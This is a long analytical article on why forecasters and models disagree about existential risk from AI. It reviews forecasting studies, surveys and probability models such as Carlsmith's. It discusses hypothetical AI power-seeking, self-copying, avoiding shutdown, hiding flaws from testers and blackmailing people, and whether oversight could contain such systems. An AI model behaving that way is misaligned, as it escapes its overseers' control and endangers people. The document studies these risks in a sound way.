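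The claim that AI dominates the uncertainty can mean two things. The first is that most of the uncertainty is about the risk from an AI that escapes human control, which is roughly Ord's "unaligned AI". This excludes pandemics and wars that people start with AI's help, so AI's share of the uncertainty can shrink if AI makes those risks worse. The second is that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how capable and how safe AI will be. This claim is easier to defend because it includes part of the uncertainty about pandemics and war.

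Even if the second claim is true, work outside AI could also reduce the uncertainty. For an AI-designed pathogen to cause an epidemic, someone must still make and release it. In the 2025 study, experts who assumed very capable AI cut their estimate by two-thirds when they also assumed safeguards, including screening of DNA orders. Learning more about whether such screening works would narrow estimates of pandemic risk even if people still disagreed about AI.

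## What do forecasters who disagree about AI risk disagree about?

Someone who puts AI risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% may expect different technology, or the same technology with different consequences. To find out which, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views to argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

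The 11 sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, some of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the two groups is not evidence about opinion in general.

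The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Ord's because it excludes a future in which an AI permanently controls the world but leaves billions of people alive and comfortable.

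| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI risk after GPT-4's release, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments.

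The groups also disagree about whether AI will kill most of humanity, so their dispute is not mainly about whether a few people would survive. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The ratio between these medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger.

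### Did the two sides understand each other?

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the new study moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants from opposing sides held about 35 moderated video calls, and most of the sceptics questioned outside experts on AI risk. Afterwards, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself.

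The sceptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The concerned group answered that survival would require many things to go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that this answer was missing from the sceptics' account of the other side.

Lack of knowledge may matter more among AI researchers in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI, most of them academics. Of these, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising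 AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the other. Causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part.

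Field also asked each respondent to read one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. With only 87 respondents left by that stage, or about 22 per text, the survey could easily have missed a small effect. But the sceptics in the institute's study had 80 hours of reading and argument, compared with five minutes in Field's survey, and their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers dismiss the subject, but not why well-informed people still disagree.

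### Events that could change their minds by 2030

The two groups may disagree because they expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events will settle the argument. To test this, participants looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think an existential catastrophe was if the event happened.

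A crux is good only if its answer is both important and uncertain. The sceptics said they would be much more worried if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first. But they put the chance of that happening by 2030 at about 0.2%, so they expected to learn very little from the question.

The crux that did most to bring opponents together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael.

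| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22.2%, using the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of one person's odds multiplied by the other's). The gap they should expect after 2030 is then:

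0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

One of the best cruxes in the study would close about one point of a 22.7-point gap. The published figure is slightly higher, at 1.2 points (about 5% of the gap), apparently because it comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

Even that small improvement appears only because the compromise figure of 22.2% is lower than Yael's own 31.5%. At 31.5%, the two possible future estimates average 22.9%, which is Yael's estimate today. This must be true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because someone who expected to be less worried on average in 2030 should already be less worried now. In a case like this, evidence can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about what the evidence will be.

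The narrowing would also come mostly from the case where testers found no such abilities by the end of 2030, which would lower Yael's estimate a little. If testers did find them, Blake's estimate would hardly change and the gap would grow to 30 points. The median sceptic's estimate would rise more than Blake's, from 0.1% to 1%, but would still be more than 20 points below the median concerned participant's.

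The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress on alignment, and the sceptics about lethal new technologies and examples of AI systems seeking power. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign of important new evidence, so this pattern needn't reflect group loyalty.

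Neither group's median participant would change their estimate if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release, although both subjects are often debated.

Despite these results, the disagreement might still shrink over the next few years. Participants considered each event separately, and several surprises together might have a much larger effect. They also spent only about ten minutes on most questions. Someone may find a better crux, although the sceptics' low initial estimates limit how good any crux can be. To be consistent, a person who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't put more than a 10% chance on later raising that estimate to 1%.

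### The same dangers at different times

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century.

Participants also estimated the chance that AI would lead to at least one of three bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median estimate for each period.

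| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics' other three figures add up to almost 40%, another case of medians that don't combine exactly. The concerned group expected nearly all of the risk to come before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later.

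An estimate that stops in 2100 therefore leaves out much of what the sceptics believe. One sceptic commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk was frighteningly high, and that the risk rose substantially over longer periods.

Timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the thousand-year question combines extinction with lesser disasters. For outcomes by 2100, the groups disagreed far more about the worst ones than about less severe ones.

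| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 4% | 2% |

The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI systems are to kill everyone without anyone intending it. Two people could therefore agree that AI has a 30% or 40% chance of doing severe harm in the next thousand years and still disagree strongly about whether humanity would survive it.

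### From capable AI to AI in control

If both groups expect AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, the sceptics must think something slows it down afterwards. When asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for this four-century gap. Even if AI can do 95% of mental tasks, the remaining 5% may include many essential ones, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Machines may learn to handle physical objects much more slowly than they learn to reason, and an AI would need physical abilities to take over resources. Companies and governments may also decide not to use the AI they build. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it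 widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development once it matched human researchers, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could persuade, pay or blackmail people to act for it. On this view, the last 5% might take years rather than centuries.

The XPT gives a rough idea of how much depends on the arrival date. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation of similar size. Hadshar reports these medians for only the people who answered that survey, so the first row differs from the main XPT results.

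| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

If nearly all the extinction risk from AI this century comes from AGI that arrives by 2070, then dividing the first row by the second gives each group's implied chance of AGI by that date, which is about 23% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. Different timelines would then explain a factor of about 1.5 in the ninefold disagreement, and different expectations about what happens after AGI arrives would explain the remaining factor of six. In percentage points, however, the gap between the groups grows from 1.8 to 5 when both assume AGI by 2070.

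Extending the forecast period by another century brings the groups' estimates much closer in relative terms, as it did in the 2023 study, because the superforecasters' estimate triples while the experts' hardly changes. The sceptics again seem to expect a longer delay between AGI and disaster.

However, the later survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters and experts had given 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100 from any cause, the same as their answers to the later survey. If they took the new question literally, assuming AGI by 2070 may not have raised their estimates at all. Most of them probably had AI in mind, but the calculation above depends on that assumption.

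### Timelines in 2026

More recent forecasts also suggest that arrival dates aren't the main source of disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran in April and May. That wave defined AGI as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

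Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, with even odds of arrival by 2050 if it happens, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' timeline was now slightly shorter than the experts', but in the next LEAP survey, a few weeks later, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was only about half the experts'.

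Both groups also raised their forecasts of how important a technology AI will be in 2040. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average forecast on a ten-point scale rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 points for superforecasters, which brought the two groups closer together.

Some forecasters expect much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. That could happen well before LEAP's milestone, when AI can do every office job at a reasonable cost. But the different milestones alone can't explain the gap between 2027 and 2050, so forecasters in the wider debate still disagree about timelines, even though timelines no longer separate LEAP's experts from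 its superforecasters.

Forecasters also disagree about what faster progress would mean for risk. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was below the lowest in the other group. Of the 22 participants who considered the effect of growth that fast, 10 thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as evidence of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that AI couldn't produce that much wealth unless people had learned to control it.

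### Tool or agent

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether a very capable AI would do anything that leads to human extinction. The sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which require killing everyone. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought other sceptics might find even this too high. Violence and deception also have drawbacks for an AI, so it might do better by trading with people or ignoring them.

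The concerned participants thought an AI could kill people without hating them. If it took land, energy or raw materials for some other purpose, people could die as a side effect, as ants do when a building project destroys their anthill. It might also kill people because they could switch it off. On this view, many different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour, so counting the goals that mention killing people is a poor way to estimate the risk.

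Field found a similar division among AI researchers. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Because the beliefs in each set tend to go together, changing someone's mind about one of them may not change their overall view. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who are sceptical about particular dangers don't dismiss the whole subject.

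The same theme appears in a much larger collection of arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises and looked for points on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. Across about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, the basic disagreements were of these kinds.

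| What the two sides disagreed about | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 40.1% |
| What will happen in the future | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

Most of the remaining 4% must concern definitions. In one comparison, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems helping to stop bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the risk at 99%, thinks no one can ever guarantee the safety of a system that can rewrite itself, and that humanity would get no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. More generally, the pessimists tended to describe AI as something that develops in ways its makers can't foresee, while the optimists described it as a product that people design.

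The small share for values is unsurprising, since few people think extinction would be good. Values could matter more if the question were whether permanent rule by a benevolent AI counts as a catastrophe. The percentages are based on the number of disagreements, not on how much each one changes anyone's estimate, so they aren't shares of the gap between 0.12% and 20%. Two human reviewers checked how the models extracted 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check didn't cover how the models classified the disagreements. The results fit the 2023 study, in which the groups also differed mostly over what AI would do and what would follow.

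### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take years to spread, people notice problems and respond, and no technology has come close to killing everyone. The sceptics thought that anyone predicting a sudden break with that record needs a very good argument, and that elaborate arguments about the future have usually been wrong. One reader of the institute's summary added that many philosophical arguments have plausible premises and convince their supporters but never win over the rest of the field. He thought that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against it.

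The concerned group started from a different precedent, the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread around the world. Humans didn't need to plan this, and the animals' long record of survival did not protect them once a more intelligent species arrived. If AI becomes much more capable than people, the slow pace of earlier human history may be just as poor a guide to what happens next.

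Both sides rely on history, but they disagree about which part of it is relevant. The comparison with other species has weaknesses. Humans design AI, whereas mammoths didn't design the humans who hunted them, and many animals have survived alongside us. One sceptic pointed out that nobody has ever tried to wipe out every last cockroach. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. But the animals that survived no longer decide what happens to most of the planet. If humanity ended up in that position, it might not count as an existential catastrophe under the study's definition, though it could easily count under Ord's.

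The complaint about long arguments also applies to both sides. In the podcast study, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. How the premises fit together matters more than their number. LeCun reaches his conclusion through three separate arguments, so it could still hold if one failed, while Yampolskiy's premises form a single connected argument.

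Another reader suggested that the concerned group has to rely on theory because the event it is worried about has never happened. That would explain why the group relies on theoretical arguments, but it wouldn't make those arguments more reliable. The institute suggests that future research examine whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects, and whether that trust is associated with better or worse forecasts.

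## Why do models of AI risk give such different answers?

Some forecasters break the argument about AI into steps, put a probability on each one and multiply the probabilities. This shows which steps two people disagree about, but it also magnifies their disagreement. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance gets a 53% chance that all six happen. At 50% per step the result is 1.6%, and at 30% it is 0.07%. Going from 30% to 90% only triples the probability of each step, but it makes the final result 729 times as large (3⁶).

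In percentage points, nearly all of that gap comes from raising the probability of each step above 50%. Going from 30% to 50% per step adds 1.5 points to the total, while going from 50% to 90% adds 52. Only someone who is confident about every step will therefore get a large total.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built the best-known model of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

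0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Open Philanthropy then asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The table shows the range of answers from the nine reviewers who gave probabilities for all six premises. The last two columns show what Carlsmith's total would be with the reviewers' lowest or highest answer for that premise and his own answers for the rest.

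| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Total with lowest | Total with highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 25% to 90% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% to 90% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 0.01% | 10.3% |
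| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 90% | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 0.06% | 12.2% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65% largely because, if the first three are true, people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. A reader who forgot this might give it 30%, which would lower the total to 2.4%.

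The third and fifth premises matter most in percentage points. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, but he worried that systems might hide their flaws or that competition would make companies careless. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

Replacing any one of Carlsmith's six probabilities with a reviewer's answer gives a total of at most 12.2%, but using the reviewers' highest answers for all six premises gives 54%. Saltelli and colleagues described this limitation of changing one input at a time, and it is severe here because the probabilities are multiplied together.

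When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for every premise, he got totals of about 1% and 40%. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, the typical one only has to rise from 46% to 86% to produce that range. He also said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Progress in AI bears most directly on the first premise, but even if that premise were certain, the product of the probabilities would rise only to 7.9%. He would add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly, which still leaves the total just under 10%. So he had probably also become more pessimistic about at least one later premise.

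The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, with 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. Those two answers alone make his result 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the highest, and calls 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that humanity could fail even if alignment was not very hard.

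### Listing the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead lists four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, either because the science is too hard (technical plateau) or because people ban the research (cultural plateau). If it does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Doom, which here means extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, requires all four to fail.

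The probability of doom is the product of four safeguards' chances of failing, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each safeguard a 10% chance of working gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in the chance that each safeguard fails becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the probability of doom.

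Cappelen and colleagues think the 90% answers are unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that to get the risk down to 5%, someone who sees an 80% chance that AI stops short of dangerous power must also see a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. Optimists do then have to justify some of their confidence, but 75% isn't extreme, and an optimist with good reasons could fairly defend it.

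Both this model and Carlsmith's multiply the chances of things going wrong, but they differ in which claims the reader has to defend, and how many. A person who is unsure about every claim and gives each one 50% gets 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from the four safeguards. Carlsmith worried about this effect and tried a three-premise version of his argument, in which the same person would get 12.5%. His own estimates for the three premises were 65%, 35% and 20%, which give 4.6%, close to his original result. He also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

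Soares raised a more fundamental objection, that survival rather than doom requires many things to go right. The table shows how much this changes the risk estimate when every step is given the same probability.

| Chance that each thing goes well | Risk if all six must go wrong | Risk if all four must go wrong | Risk if any one of four going wrong is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.8% | 24.0% | 99.2% |
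| 50% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 34.4% |

Neither structure is right for every part of the problem. A permanent worldwide ban would be enough on its own, so it belongs in a model where any one safeguard can save us. Oversight, one of the four safeguards that Cappelen and colleagues consider, has to keep working, so it depends on a very long series of things all going right. They argue that small risks will add up over the next few thousand years as people build more powerful systems and safety methods sometimes lag behind. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

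This also means that their 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% are estimates of different things. Carlsmith's estimate only covers the period up to 2070, and he says a later end date would raise it.

### Upper and lower bounds

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that a list of survival stories gives too high a risk if it misses a way to survive, while an argument for catastrophe gives too low a risk if it misses a way catastrophe could happen. He suggests treating the first estimate as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

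Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world where many powerful AI systems, none of them on our side, keep one another from taking over. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree to add this as a fifth story and accept that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubt that it overestimates the risk by much, because they think their list covers most plausible ways to survive.

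The bounds account only for omissions, though. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound for someone who accepts his six probabilities, but the same premises give 0.4% with the probabilities assigned by another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel. Two people could follow Dung's advice and end up with ranges that don't overlap. To be comparable, their estimates would also need to use the same end date and definition of catastrophe.

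### Safeguards that fail together

Cappelen and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model from accident prevention, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses the same model for technical safety methods. Having several safeguards helps much less if whatever makes one fail also makes the others fail.

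Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the four safeguards are linked in this way. People will probably need AI to help them watch over very powerful AI. If alignment has failed, they can't trust the AI doing the watching, so that kind of oversight fails too. Suppose that half of the original 50% chance for oversight came from methods that need aligned AI. Only 25% is left once alignment has failed, and the risk becomes:

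0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

That is one and a half times the original 6.25%. A ban on research is also a crude form of oversight, but the model applies oversight only after a ban has failed. If Grossi splits the methods into three equal groups, those that need alignment, those that need a ban and those that need neither, the risk rises to 10.4%.

Grossi's objection is good, but it applies to the 50% answers, not the formula. Cappelen and colleagues already ask for the chance that oversight works *given* that everything else has failed, so a careful reader would have lowered that number anyway. The exact size of Grossi's correction also depends on treating the possibilities as equally likely because he has no reason to favour any of them, a principle he admits is controversial.

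Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an accident leads to an attempted ban, and research loses its funding. Powerful AI still arrives later, mostly by improving itself, and people understand it less well than they would have without the ban. A modeler can include this effect in the formula's probability that oversight fails, but the four-part list doesn't mention it.

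Grossi's other criticism uses the distinction economists draw between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The obvious way to fix an incomplete list is to add a catch-all, "some other way to survive", but nobody can say how likely that is. Giving it a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%. If it contained four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 0.39%. Grossi concludes that the model may not support a definite number or even a range, only a figure that depends on what the catch-all is assumed to contain.

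His example changes the risk sixteenfold, but by less than six percentage points. The same problem causes a larger percentage-point change for a pessimist. If each of the original four safeguards has only a 10% chance of working, adding four more like them lowers the risk from 66% to 43%.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

All of these calculations use a single number for each step, even when the person giving it is very unsure. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's 2022 entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, argues that this hides how low the risk probably is. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk and related subjects, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018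 to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. The central estimate was 1.6%, whereas multiplying the survey's average answers and ignoring uncertainty gave 18.7%. Bates concludes that the risk from out-of-control AI is probably low, although there is a small chance that it is very high.

The skew arises because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the result.

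A simpler example shows both the effect and the flaw in the conclusion. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a 90% or a 30% chance, independently of the others. Multiplying the six chances gives results from 0.07% to 53%. The average is 4.7%, but about two-thirds of the results are below it. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the results together and taking a root, is only 2.0%.

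Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which is usually close to the geometric mean of the probabilities when most of them are small. A reader commented on *Dissolving AI Risk* that the main text didn't make this clear, and Bates accepted the criticism. The choice of average matters because the ordinary average of the simulated results was roughly 15%, about what the Future Fund already believed.

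If the simulated results represent different worlds we might live in, the right probability of catastrophe is their ordinary average. If half of 100 planets have a 53% risk and the other half have a 0.07% risk, we should expect about 27 catastrophes, and someone who didn't know which kind of planet they lived on should put the risk at 27%. The geometric mean, 2%, would be far too low. It is easier to defend as a way to combine different people's opinions, but then the simulation describes opinions and doesn't show that we probably live in a low-risk world.

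The simulation also assumes the steps are unrelated. It may combine one person's answer about alignment with another person's answer about whether humanity could regain control, even though people who are pessimistic about one are often pessimistic about the other. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated.

This effect can be large. When each of the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report has their own answers multiplied together, the products average 11.2%. Mixing answers across reviewers at random, as Bates's method does, lowers the average to 5.6%, because a few reviewers gave high answers throughout and the mixing separates those answers. In the invented example, making all six steps high or low together raises the average from 4.7% to 27%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 2.0% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the correlation at all.

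Bates's more modest point still holds despite these objections. An average of 15% can come from a wide mixture of very low and very high estimates, and finding out which are right would be more useful than refining the average. According to Bates, the most useful step to study is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts thought we would fail about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' results. The containment step corresponds to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which also affects his total the most.

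### Turning the diagram into software

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users set a slider for each premise, compare their result with the reviewers' and choose how much weight to give each reviewer. They can also add "outside view" arguments, which skip the individual steps and compare AI with other cases, such as the rise of humans over other species.

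The article's main argument for software is that it makes people discuss particular assumptions instead of conclusions. Its example is a long dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after they started using a shared model. That is encouraging, but those platforms already existed and people could inspect them.

When a model only multiplies the probabilities of its premises, halving any one of them halves the result, so no premise has more built-in influence than another. The most important premises are then the ones people disagree about most, which for Carlsmith's reviewers were the third and fifth. Averaging the result with an outside view reduces the effect of changing a premise. If the premises give 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and the user gives the premises three times as much weight, the average is 4%. Halving a premise then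 lowers the average to 2.1%, slightly more than half of 4%, because the outside view stays at 1%.

The software also fits a curve to the answers for each question to represent the spread of expert opinion. The reviewers' median risk is 9.15%, and the combined curve gives only about a 5% chance that the risk is above 27%. But three of the 12 reviewers whose estimates are public gave 30% or more. Fitting the questions separately probably explains some of the difference, since it can lose the same correlation that Bates's method lost.

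Models of this kind still depend mostly on opinion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. It recommends using incident reports, tests of AI systems and studies of how much AI helps people do harm. Such evidence could improve estimates of how much easier AI makes an attack. It would help less in estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise, because no AI system has yet caused a disaster from which we could learn how people respond.

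### Inputs and structure

Carlsmith's nine reviewers all used the same six premises, so the differences between their products come entirely from their inputs. Those products run from almost zero to 44%. Putting them into Ord's table in place of his AI estimate gives a total risk of anything from 8.7% to 48.5%. By comparison, Grossi's correction for linked safeguards, from 6.25% to 10.4%, would change Ord's total only from 14.4% to 18.2%. (The end dates differ, so this compares only the sizes of the effects.)

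A model's structure affects pessimists' estimates more. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, the highest of the nine products, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he thought multiplying many stages biases the answer downwards. Eli Lifland's answers multiply to 30%, which he raised to between 35% and 40% to cover existential catastrophes from AI that Carlsmith's argument leaves out. For someone whose answers multiply to 0.4%, a similar proportional change would hardly affect the total.

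Switching from "everything must go wrong" to "everything must go right" could in theory change the result far more, from 6% to 94% if there are four steps with a 50% chance each. In practice, people adjust their answers when the structure changes, as Carlsmith did with his three-premise version. So most of the spread among these estimates comes from the inputs, but the inputs depend partly on the structure each person has in mind. Soares put a 95% chance on catastrophe assuming only that such AI can be built and is hard to align, and he could hardly have chosen that number without already believing that survival requires many things to go right.

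## Can anyone's estimate be shown to be better than the others?

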